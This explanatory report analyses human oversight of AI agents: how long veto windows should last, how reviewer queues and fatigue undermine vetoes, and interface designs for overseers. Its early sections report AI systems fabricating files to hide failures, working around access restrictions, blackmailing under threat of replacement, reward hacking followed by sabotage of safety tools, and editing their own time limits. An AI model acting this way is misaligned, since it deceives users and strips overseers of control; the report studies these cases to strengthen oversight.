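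Agents can already influence the people around them. Anthropic published case studies in 2026, including some in which one agent steered a human coworker and another coached a human proxy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a separate study in which agents concealed failures from users, for example by making up files or replacing sources they could not reach. These cases show that models have the necessary skills, but not what caused the behaviour. An agent may hide a failure because training rewarded convincing reports, regardless of whether its overseers were tired or slow.

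Defenders of preference-based training can reply that people can give misleading requests low ratings. Mitchell and colleagues answer that tired people are the least likely to notice such requests, so a developer would have to check approvals against an independent measure of review quality. They also suggest watching whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, which would detect an agent adapting during a session. To find out whether training on approvals causes this, researchers would have to compare requests from before and after training, using rested reviewers who don't know which are which.

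### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unwanted behaviour by Claude on real websites and systems. It covers cases in which Claude got around limits on data or tools, exploited a basic software flaw, or submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the US government agencies that owned some of the websites.

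*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean-language summary of unintended behavior in evaluations of Claude models, reports that most cases were what Anthropic calls persistence. The agent could not finish its task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases described in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, so they can't be explained by the agent having been told to attack something. They are the best evidence here that deployment-grade models sometimes continue when they should stop.

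It is weaker evidence about delay. Persistence, as Anthropic defines it, begins when the agent can't finish the task as given, whereas delay matters when the agent could finish it properly, but only later. Waiting alone would not have given the agent access to data that required a fee or an access token. But a person might have supplied the token, and an agent that had learned to avoid slow answers might not have asked for it. The incident categories don't show whether that happened in any of the cases, so they can neither establish nor rule out that delay played a part.

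Incidents also don't show how common the behaviour is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found circumvention of restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a small test would probably miss the behaviour, but a heavily used model could still do it every day.

### Pressure, unclear instructions and plain error

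An agent might work around a restriction because failing the task earns a low score, even if no overseer kept it waiting. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a study of an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model that they labelled "desperation". It rose under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. In the blackmail test, the pressure included news that the model would soon be replaced. The study suggests that pressure can increase rule-breaking, but it does not isolate the effect of a deadline or a slow overseer.

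Poor instructions explain some cases. Anthropic thought that clearer statements of the target, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the October failures. It added that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on alignment training and automated classifiers. If an agent breaches a hold it didn't know about, the instruction was bad, and we can't infer from the breach what the agent has learned to avoid.

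But misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed earlier incidents in which models had attacked real systems during security exercises. When its researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely but still attacked. However, the models never strayed from the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide the evidence, and sometimes tried to stop the task. This looks more like models pursuing an assignment too far than trying to avoid human control.

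Training could also teach agents to undermine oversight as a side effect. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a 2025 experiment in which a model that Anthropic trained in real coding environments learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The model then hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. If that can happen, an agent may learn to undermine review from rewards unrelated to waiting, and removing the penalty for waiting would not prevent it.

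An agent may skip a necessary question simply by mistake. If it misjudges what it is allowed to do, it will probably ask needless questions as well as skip necessary ones. A penalty for waiting should reduce both kinds of question, so counting the needless ones helps to distinguish a careless agent from one that has learned to avoid asking.

The explanations also predict different remedies.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce the behaviour |
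|---|---|
| Learned cost of waiting | Faster answers during training, or an objective that stops the clock during review |
| Task pressure | A smaller penalty for leaving the task unfinished, with the same delay |
| Unclear instructions | An explicit statement of what needs approval |
| Plain error | Better information about which approvals are still pending |
| General habit of exploiting flaws | Fewer exploitable rewards anywhere in training |

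### An experiment on overseer delay

None of the training experiments described above varied how long a person takes to deliberate. The gridworld agents lost points while they were stuck, but they were not waiting for an answer. The Oversight Game gave the same penalty for a question however long the answer took, and the clarification experiments rewarded the use and content of questions. The central claim, that agents learn to avoid slow overseers, therefore remains a plausible prediction.

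A direct test could involve training several copies of one language model on the same database tasks in a sealed environment. Some actions would require approval. The software would block these until an answer arrived and record every attempt to carry them out early. It would also allow some ways around approval that the instructions clearly forbid, such as making many small edits.

An experiment could train copies of an agent under an overseer who makes the same decisions for every copy, after either ten seconds or ten minutes. Half of the copies at each speed would lose points for elapsed time. If this penalty teaches agents to avoid review, the copies that are penalized for ten-minute waits should change the most. If the copies that wait ten minutes without a penalty change just as much, something else about the long wait is responsible.

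Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, a software test would take ten minutes and the overseer would answer immediately. If these agents learned to skip the test as often as other copies skipped approval, the agents would have learned to avoid delay in general rather than oversight in particular. In the second, the overseer would approve sound requests after one minute and reject bad ones after ten. An agent in this group might learn that a long silence means a rejection is likely and withdraw the request, or it might learn to act before the overseer can refuse.

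After training, every copy would get the same new tasks, with the same delays and no points lost for time. Researchers would count the questions each copy asked when asking was optional, separating those whose answers would have changed the outcome from those that were needless. Reviewers would not know which copy had written each request, and more wrong approvals or shorter reviews would indicate that requests had become easier to approve. Researchers would separately count attempts to act during a hold. Half of the tasks could have a deadline, to measure whether time pressure increases rule-breaking regardless of training.

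Such a test has to be large if breaches are rare. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in breaches from 0.5% to 1% of tasks, at the usual significance level, would require about 4,700 test tasks per group. Each group would also need several separate training runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce agents with different habits, and testing a single run on thousands of tasks would not reveal that variation.

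A finding of no effect would mean little if the copies never tried a forbidden detour during training, since they could not have learned that it saved time. The researchers would have to report how often each copy tried one, and perhaps start some copies with examples of the detours. If those copies then took more detours, that would show that a penalty for waiting can strengthen a habit the agent already has. An increase among the other copies would show that agents can develop the habit without examples.

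## How long a veto window must last, and what silence should mean

An agent that has learned nothing bad in training can still act without real review if its veto window closes too soon. A designer has to choose how long the window lasts and what happens if no one responds before it closes. Sixty seconds may be plenty if silence only postpones a deletion, but half an hour may be too short if silence permits it.

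### The four parts of a veto

To stop an action, an overseer has to notice the request, understand it, decide against it, and act before it is too late. The table gives invented times for the online shop's overseer and the old discount codes.

| Part | What she does | Ordinary case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the message | 10 seconds | 20 minutes, because she is in a meeting |
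| Understanding | Reads the request and recalls what the column holds | 25 seconds | 3 minutes, because she hasn't looked at this table for months |
| Deciding | Works out whether anybody needs the codes | 20 seconds | 12 minutes, while she waits for finance to reply |
| Acting | Presses the stop button | 5 seconds | 1 minute, because she has to log in again |
| Total | | 1 minute | 36 minutes |

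A five-minute window based on her average response time can be far too short for her slow answers. If nine requests in ten take her one minute and the tenth takes 36, the average is 4.5 minutes. Five minutes would then cover 90% of her answers, but the other 10% could include most of her objections, since those are usually her slowest answers.

The four parts of a veto don't vary independently, since a strange request takes longer both to understand and to decide on. So a designer should time whole vetoes, from the notice to the moment the stop takes effect, instead of adding up an average for each part. If a stop command takes 20 seconds to reach the database, a 60-second window leaves the overseer only 40 seconds to respond.

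### How long drivers take to take over

A partly self-driving car sometimes prompts its driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the prompt, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

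Each of these figures is an average over a group of drivers. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions are the outliers in the distribution. Groups with slower averages also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the spread.

In the slowest condition, from an experiment by Politis and colleagues, drivers were given a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has the long right tail typical of response times, a 20-second window would have cut off about 40% of the drivers. To cover 95% of them, the window would have had to last about 37 seconds.

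People also take longer to respond when they have more time. In experiments that compared time budgets, drivers with the larger budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over. An earlier review found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. Another review linked longer budgets to slower but better takeovers, so the 1.14-second average doesn't mean that drivers need only 1.14 seconds. Response times recorded under a short deadline show how fast people can react when rushed, and a system that uses them to set its veto window will keep people rushed.

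Part of the delay is the time it takes to notice the request. Drivers asked to take over from an automated car responded 1.41 seconds faster when the request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although few studies tested this. Holding a device such as a phone slowed them by 1.33 seconds. They were also one second faster the second time they took over. An overseer who vetoes something twice a year gets little practice, so tests in which people veto every few minutes will make her seem faster than she is.

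The drivers' response times don't apply to office work. Drivers know roughly what they have to do, and these studies measure the time until their first action, whether or not they have understood the situation. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

### One reviewer and a growing queue

An overseer who needs two minutes for each review can still take twenty minutes to answer if other requests are ahead in the queue. The standard single-server queue model shows how quickly such delays develop. It assumes that requests arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and that one reviewer handles them in order. Her review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2 minutes, so most are short and a few are long. She can handle μ = 30 requests an hour if she never pauses.

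In this model, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

1/(μ − λ),

and the probability that an answer takes longer than t is

e^(−(μ − λ)t).

At 20 requests an hour, answers take 6 minutes on average, and 43% take more than 5 minutes. At 27 an hour, the average rises to 20 minutes and the share to 78%. She still reviews at the same speed, but a third more requests have used up most of her spare time, so the queue rarely clears.

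Suppose the shop's agents act if they hear nothing for 5 minutes. Assume also that 2% of requests are bad and that she refuses every bad request she reviews. The last two columns of the table show what happens over 100 hours.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 5 minutes | Window that would cover 95% of answers | Bad requests vetoed in time | Bad requests that go ahead |
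|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 19% | 9 minutes | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 43% | 18 minutes | 23 | 17 |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 78% | 60 minutes | 12 | 42 |

The number of successful vetoes peaks at about 19 requests an hour. Beyond that, each agent the shop adds leads to more bad requests and fewer successful vetoes, even though the overseer works harder and makes no mistakes.

Some of this loss is avoidable. In the model, she reviews every request in order, including those whose window has already closed. If the software removed each request from her queue when its window closed, she would spend all her time on actions she could still stop. She would answer 80% of requests in time at 20 an hour and 74% at 27. Her vetoes over 100 hours would rise from 32 to 40 as the load grew, instead of falling from 23 to 12. But 14 bad requests would still go ahead at the higher load, compared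 with 8 at the lower one.

During an overload, the consent rule limits the queue's growth because an agent waiting for approval usually sends few new requests. Under the exception rule, each agent carries on when its five-minute timer runs out and sends more.

Real waits can be longer or shorter than this model predicts. Requests come in bursts, which lengthens the waits. Tired reviewers skim, which shortens the waits but lets more bad requests through. People also need time to regain their grasp of a situation when they switch tasks. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* added several kinds of waiting to a simulation of how many drones one person can control. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because of delays from losing track of the situation. It fell by 36% even with highly automated management by exception, which should shorten the queue.

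### Experiments on consent and veto

Requiring explicit approval doesn't ensure an informed decision. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In some descents the instruction combined incompatible goals, and in others the cockpit automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. Pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead.

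The pilots did worst when the problem lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, and they missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected. The shop's overseer could make the same mistake if she approved deleting the discount codes and the command also deleted the order records linked to them. Olson and Sarter attribute the difficulty to poor feedback and to the pilots' trouble predicting what the system would do next. A longer window would ease the time pressure, but it wouldn't reveal an effect that the display leaves out.

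Drone simulations allow a more direct comparison of the two rules. In an early experiment by Ruff and others, people controlling several remote vehicles did clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control. In another simulation, one person managed four armed drones under time pressure. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to more strikes on friendly targets. A designer who looked only at average performance in the second simulation would choose the exception rule and miss the errors that a veto is supposed to prevent.

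*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of later US Air Force simulations. In the first, people supervised one or three drones and planned routes with three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time checking an imperfect aid, so a veto window based on how long people took with less automation would have been too short. In a later experiment, participants became complacent at the higher level and, for instance, missed a wrong route after a run of correct ones. People can thus take longer than expected to check an automated proposal at first, and then stop checking.

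Those simulations also show a drawback of giving every action its own rule. Participants assigned tasks to the drones and then planned new routes. They finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation, and a follow-up experiment linked mixed levels to mode errors. An overseer whose silence means "no" for one request and "yes" for the next could easily confuse the two. A shop that wants different rules for different actions should have only a few, based on a distinction the overseer can remember, such as whether the action is reversible.

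In one experiment, participants could change the level of automation in an image-analysis task at any time. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the level at which the system acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose the level that required their consent. This link between personality and preference is a reason not to let each overseer choose the rule for irreversible actions.

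In the Air Force work, one system with a performance trigger raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it, and tended to keep people at the high level, where complacency is more likely. The researchers corrected this by making it easier for the system to lower the level than to raise it. An adaptive veto window needs a similar bias, so that one slow objection lengthens the window by more than several quick approvals shorten it.

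It isn't clear that adapting to the individual helps much. When 24 people did the image task, those whose automation responded to their performance did not do significantly better than those whose automation changed on a schedule. The test was imperfect because the groups also differed in how many automation changes they experienced.

### Ten seconds before the car stops itself

The version of *UN Regulation No. 157* that took effect in January 2023 sets a minimum wait for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. When a system meets a situation it can't handle, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system begins a controlled stop no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. During the stop, the hazard lights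 are on and the car normally slows at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take over any time before the car stops.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at the normal limit takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the driver has about 19 seconds in all. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which at full speed means at least 524 metres ahead.

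Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite give some support to the ten-second figure. One judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. The drivers with the 60-second countdown averaged almost twice that, but they had little reason to hurry. Ten seconds is also a minimum under the regulation, since it separately requires enough time for a safe transition.

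The system may skip the wait and start the controlled stop immediately after a severe failure, and it must brake or swerve without asking if a collision is imminent.

The regulation also requires the car to infer whether its driver is available. If the car hasn't detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over, and the usual ten-second wait then applies. The car therefore asks sooner when the driver seems inattentive, but gives the driver just as long to answer. The shop's agent could likewise respond to signs of absence by sending a reminder rather than shortening the window.

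### A fighter jet that waits until almost the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters has far less time. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the manoeuvre as coming "at the last instance".

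The engineers needed the collision avoidance system to pull the aircraft up late enough for pilots to accept it and early enough to save them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how they found that moment. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. From these flights, the engineers worked out how close to a crash the aircraft had to be before pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The system has to act between that point and the last point at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, a period called the "nuisance budget".

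Auto GCAS uses human timing to delay its action until an alert pilot should already have pulled up. By contrast, a timer set from an overseer's typical approval time acts as soon as most routine answers would have arrived.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has three design priorities, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last, though it is the system's purpose, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and if it interrupted them needlessly it would often be off when they needed it. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, report that civilian pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that are prone to false alarms. They therefore want a civilian version to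 activate as late as possible, and to let the pilot disconnect it at once if it activates by mistake.

The test team found it harder to decide how much the pilot should be able to override. It at first allowed a full override, but according to Mark Skoog, a member of the team quoted in a document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, an override lasting 0.3 seconds could add hundreds of feet to the loss of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery to prevent accidental overrides. The pilot could still pull up harder, within limits, or deliberately veto the recovery by switching the system off with a paddle on the control stick.

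In testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Airman Magazine describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 G. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before the system recovered it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

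The table compares both designs with the shop's agent under the exception rule.

| | Regulation 157 | Auto GCAS | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it waits | At least 10 seconds after asking | Until shortly before recovery becomes impossible | 60 seconds |
| What silence leads to | The car stops | The aircraft climbs | The agent deletes the column |
| What the human can do afterwards | Drive on | Fly on | Restore a backup and lose recent orders |

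In the two vehicles, silence interrupts the trip and leads to the safest action available, whereas the agent treats silence as permission to complete its own plan. Auto GCAS also works because software can calculate when the aircraft must pull up to avoid a crash, and a pilot who hasn't done so by then very probably can't or is unaware of the danger. The old column has no such deadline, and an engineer who is still silent may be halfway through her review.

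### Four things to do when nobody answers

A system whose request goes unanswered can proceed, wait, do only the reversible part of the work, or pass the request to another person. The best choice depends on the request, as three examples from the shop show.

| Default | Delete the old column | Block a stolen password | Start a sale at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | May destroy codes that finance needs | Stops the thief, but may lock out an employee | Starts on time, but a wrong price may sell stock at a loss |
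| Hold | Wastes a little storage | Leaves the thief inside | Disappoints customers |
| Reversible part only | Hide the column and keep the data | Block the password but keep the account | Take orders but charge no cards until morning |
| Pass to another person | Works if that person knows who uses the codes | Works if somebody is on call | Works if the sales manager is awake |

Holding is the natural default for an irreversible action that isn't urgent. Its main weakness is that held work piles up, which tempts a team to switch the checks off altogether.

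Doing the reversible part first gives the overseer more time to veto the irreversible part. That extra time must be long enough for problems to appear. If finance uses the codes once a quarter, hiding the column for a month before deleting it may reveal nothing, because nobody will have looked for the codes. The column should stay hidden for more than three months. Some actions also look reversible when they are not. The shop can correct a wrong price in a second, but it can't take back an email that announced the price to customers.

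Passing the request on helps if the next person has the time and knowledge to review it. Suppose two equally qualified reviewers each receive 20 requests an hour. If they share one queue, so that whoever is free takes the next request, the average time to an answer falls from 6 minutes to 3.6, and the share of answers that take over 5 minutes falls from 43% to 25%. But a colleague who has never dealt with finance may approve the deletion within seconds, and an agent that keeps passing a request on until somebody says yes bypasses the first person's doubts. The first overseer's unfinished review should therefore be passed on with the request, and any refusal should stand until someone with the authority to reverse it does so deliberately.

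Proceeding suits urgent actions, and a simple comparison helps to decide when the window should close. Another minute of waiting is worthwhile if

(chance of an objection in that minute) × (harm it would prevent) > (harm from a minute's delay).

If a wrong deletion does as much harm as 2,000 minutes of delay, the agent should wait another minute whenever the chance of an objection in that minute is above 0.05%. If blocking the wrong password does as much harm as two minutes of theft, it should wait another minute only when that chance is above 50%.

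An agent that decides minute by minute whether to keep waiting can still stop too early. While the overseer is in a 40-minute meeting, the chance of an objection in the next minute is close to zero, so the rule would let the agent delete the column. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she will object once she gets back and has had five minutes to read. Waiting would then delay the deletion by 45 minutes and prevent expected harm worth 100. The agent has to compare the whole remaining wait with the harm, so it needs a rough estimate of when she will return.

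A designer could avoid part of this problem by starting the clock when the overseer opens the request. An unopened request would then never expire, and the window would only have to give her time to understand the request, decide and act. Urgent requests would still need a clock that starts immediately. Opening a request also doesn't prove that she is reading it, since she may open it and then take a phone call.

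### What a legal duty of oversight leaves open

The European Union's AI Act includes requirements for human oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that the Act presents oversight as an effective way to regulate AI without giving evidence that it works or clearly defining what it requires. Standards bodies must therefore work out what counts as meaningful oversight. Manheim and Homewood repeat the legal scholar Koulu's warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

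They also separate control, which can prevent a failure before or while the system runs, from oversight, which in their usage mostly happens afterwards or at the management level. A veto window gives the overseer control while it is open. After it closes, she can only read the log, repair the damage and perhaps change the rules. A company that calls both "human oversight" hides the difference that matters most for an irreversible action.

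A formal right to veto may prevent little harm if the reviewer lacks time to use it. With 27 requests an hour and a five-minute window, the shop could truthfully say that a human may veto every action its agents take, even though she reaches only 22% of them before the window closes.

Manheim and Homewood want organisations to document how they supervise a system, what the supervision should achieve and how it does so. For a veto window, a useful record would include how long the window lasts, what happens if nobody objects, and how many objections came too late. To count late objections, the organisation would have to keep the "object" button working after the agent has acted and count the presses.

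## Interface designs that help overseers use their time

A longer veto window helps only if the overseer can use the extra minutes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to list what people need in order to supervise AI agents: to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it, and step in before a failure grows. A longer window provides only more time to step in. If the online shop's overseer has ten minutes but sees only a command and a button, she may spend nine of them finding out what the command would do.

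### Reviewing a plan or a batch

Suppose the shop's agent needs 40 commands to tidy the database. At eight seconds per prompt, the overseer spends over five minutes reviewing them one at a time, without seeing how they fit together. If she reviews a plan instead, she can spend the same five minutes considering the whole task before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, which suggests that they read the plans. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends combining plan previews with a separate confirmation for any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual, so she would still have to confirm the deletion separately.

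A plan can also leave important choices open. In the workflow described in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent looks for these choices before executing the plan and asks the user about them before doing any work that depends on the answer. The shop's agent might ask whether "unused" means unread for a month or for a quarter. She could answer in ten seconds, and the question might remind her that finance reads the codes.

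The main weakness of plan review is that the agent may not do what the plan describes. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had approved a plan to run the experiments within the limit would not have approved this edit. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

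Some people barely look at the plan behind an AI-written draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people reviewed drafts and their plans. Five concentrated on the draft first, and three used the plan only for reference.

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, so a ten-step batch would not be unusual. The overseer can judge related changes side by side, but a bad one is easier to miss among nine good ones. Because the steps have already run by the time she sees them, a batch should contain only steps she can undo.

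### Previews of what the action will do

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of its 290 user reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Better previews would directly address only those 31. They could plausibly also help by persuading people to leave prompting on, but the reports don't show whether they would.

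The most reliable preview comes from the system that will carry out the action. The shop's database could run the deletion provisionally, count what would disappear, and undo it. If its logs go back far enough, the preview could read "deletes 48,000 values, last read by a finance report 71 days ago", which is the fact the overseer was searching her messages for. The agent's own summary might just be "removes unused discount codes". The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action without recommending approval, a practice worth copying.

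An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some indirect support for showing people the relevant evidence. In one task, the coding agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. Across 71 tasks with a hidden defect of this kind, participants did some extra checking in 65, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35, so getting the right evidence was harder than understanding it. People who are handed the evidence may recognise the defect less often, because those who produced it had already thought about what could go wrong.

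Salerno and colleagues want interfaces to show clearly whether an action can be reversed, and to separate refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. The shop's interface could offer two buttons, "not this command" and "leave this column alone". If the overseer pressed the second, an agent that then emptied the column through small edits would clearly be breaking an instruction.

### Showing the mode, the next step and the time left

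*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of CODA, an assistant that takes over routine tasks from air traffic controllers, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, but never the job of keeping aircraft apart. In Manual mode it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light mode it offers to take a task and waits for approval (the consent rule). In Proactive-Strong mode it takes the task and notifies the controller, who can veto (the exception rule).

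The display groups flights into columns by who is handling them, beside a timeline of upcoming tasks. When CODA proposes or makes a change, a short note covers which flight is affected, why the change is needed now, what happens if the controller does nothing, and what the controller can still do. A similar note at the shop might read "The next step is to delete the old column from the live database. This step is waiting for you. If you do nothing, the column stays." With only a countdown, she would have to guess what would happen if she didn't respond.

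Eight expert controllers took part in three workshops on the design. The prototype gave them five seconds to veto. They called this much too short, suggested ten or fifteen, and wanted to be able to reclaim a task until the assistant had started on it. They also asked for about five minutes' notice of mode changes and a symbol next to any value that CODA had changed. Most of these requests came up in the last workshop, which only two of the experts attended, and the paper doesn't report whether the changes improved controllers' work. The experiment with army aviators also didn't settle whether more information about the automation helps.

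Such displays take up attention. The controllers wanted short notices, with details available on request, and one warned about losing time to checking the assistant. A separate screen could easily become one more thing to monitor.

### Keeping the early steps reversible

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* also recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution wherever the task allows. The shop's agent could run its commands on a copy of the database and then ask the overseer to approve a single switch to the updated copy. If she reviews each finished part while the agent works on the next, ten minutes of review add very little to a 40-minute job, and her hesitation delays only the switch.

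Keeping a copy takes storage, and the agent has to merge in any orders that arrive while it works. The overseer may also feel she ought to approve the switch, because by the time the agent asks, refusing would throw away 40 minutes of work. That is a guess, but she would need to refuse less often at this stage if she reviewed the plan first.

CODA has a defined commit point. If the controller reclaims a task before that point, the assistant cancels its action. After that point, the controller can only take over the consequences and correct them by the normal procedures. An interface for AI agents should make the commit point just as visible, because an "undo" button that only starts a repair could mislead an overseer into approving an action too early.

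### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people must think about a problem before they can accept a recommendation. They might have to commit to their own answer first, or wait before the recommendation appears. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing designs online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with its confidence level. Others used the cognitive forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or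 click to see it. The rest had no AI help. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Result | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much better on these questions without the AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no good reason to prefer commitment to a simple wait.

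Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference: participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, those averages imply that forcing lowered success on the AI's correct suggestions from about 72% to 67%. If an overseer showed the same pattern with 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, she would catch about four more bad ones and wrongly refuse about 49 more good ones. That would be worthwhile only if a bad action did at least 13 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. Forcing is therefore probably worthwhile for a deletion from the live database but not for a log search. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest reserving the strongest forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

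When the AI was wrong, people in this experiment did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. People often cite this correlation as showing that users dislike the designs that help them most, but somebody who notices an AI's mistakes also has a good reason to like it less, whatever the interface. On average, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, which is not a significant difference. Both ratings were higher than the rating for having no AI (3.13). The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also gained most from forcing.

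Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on AI plans with 214 people and five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work significantly less often than the "what if" group, without a higher mental load, but it did not do significantly better than the group with no forcing. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no forcing. The two analyses point in opposite directions, so the trial only weakly supports putting such questions into an agent's approval prompts.

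A request to delete a column reveals the agent's recommendation, so the overseer can't form her own view before seeing it. The shop could instead ask her to name the column's last user before the approve button works. If she doesn't know, she has a reason to wait.

### An inventory of mostly untested ideas

Mitchell and colleagues collected many such designs into an inventory for developers and for the organisations that deploy agents. They took most from earlier research, added two of their own, and tested none of the designs in the paper. The table gives a selection.

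| Item | What changes for the overseer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | She records her view before seeing the agent's | Helped when the AI was wrong, in the meal experiment |
| Delay and choice | She decides whether and when to see the AI's output | Same experiment, similar result |
| Reasoning probes | She answers a short question before an important approval | Mixed, in the trial with writing plans |
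| Batch review | She sees related changes together | Untested in the paper |
| Falling review times or refusals | Her organisation looks for signs of fading attention | Untested in the paper |
| Evidence-seeking | Her organisation checks whether she asks for more information when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Planted errors | She sometimes gets a request with a known fault | Anthropic measured testers this way, but not whether it improves review |
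| Style and fatigue | Her organisation checks whether the agent's style changes as she tires | New proposal, untested |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | She stops or changes tasks before she tires | Untested in the paper |

Breaks and planted errors have an advantage over reasoning probes because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment. A tired overseer can click through a probe as easily as through a prompt, but her shift ends whether or not she is paying attention.

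### Measuring whether anybody is really reviewing

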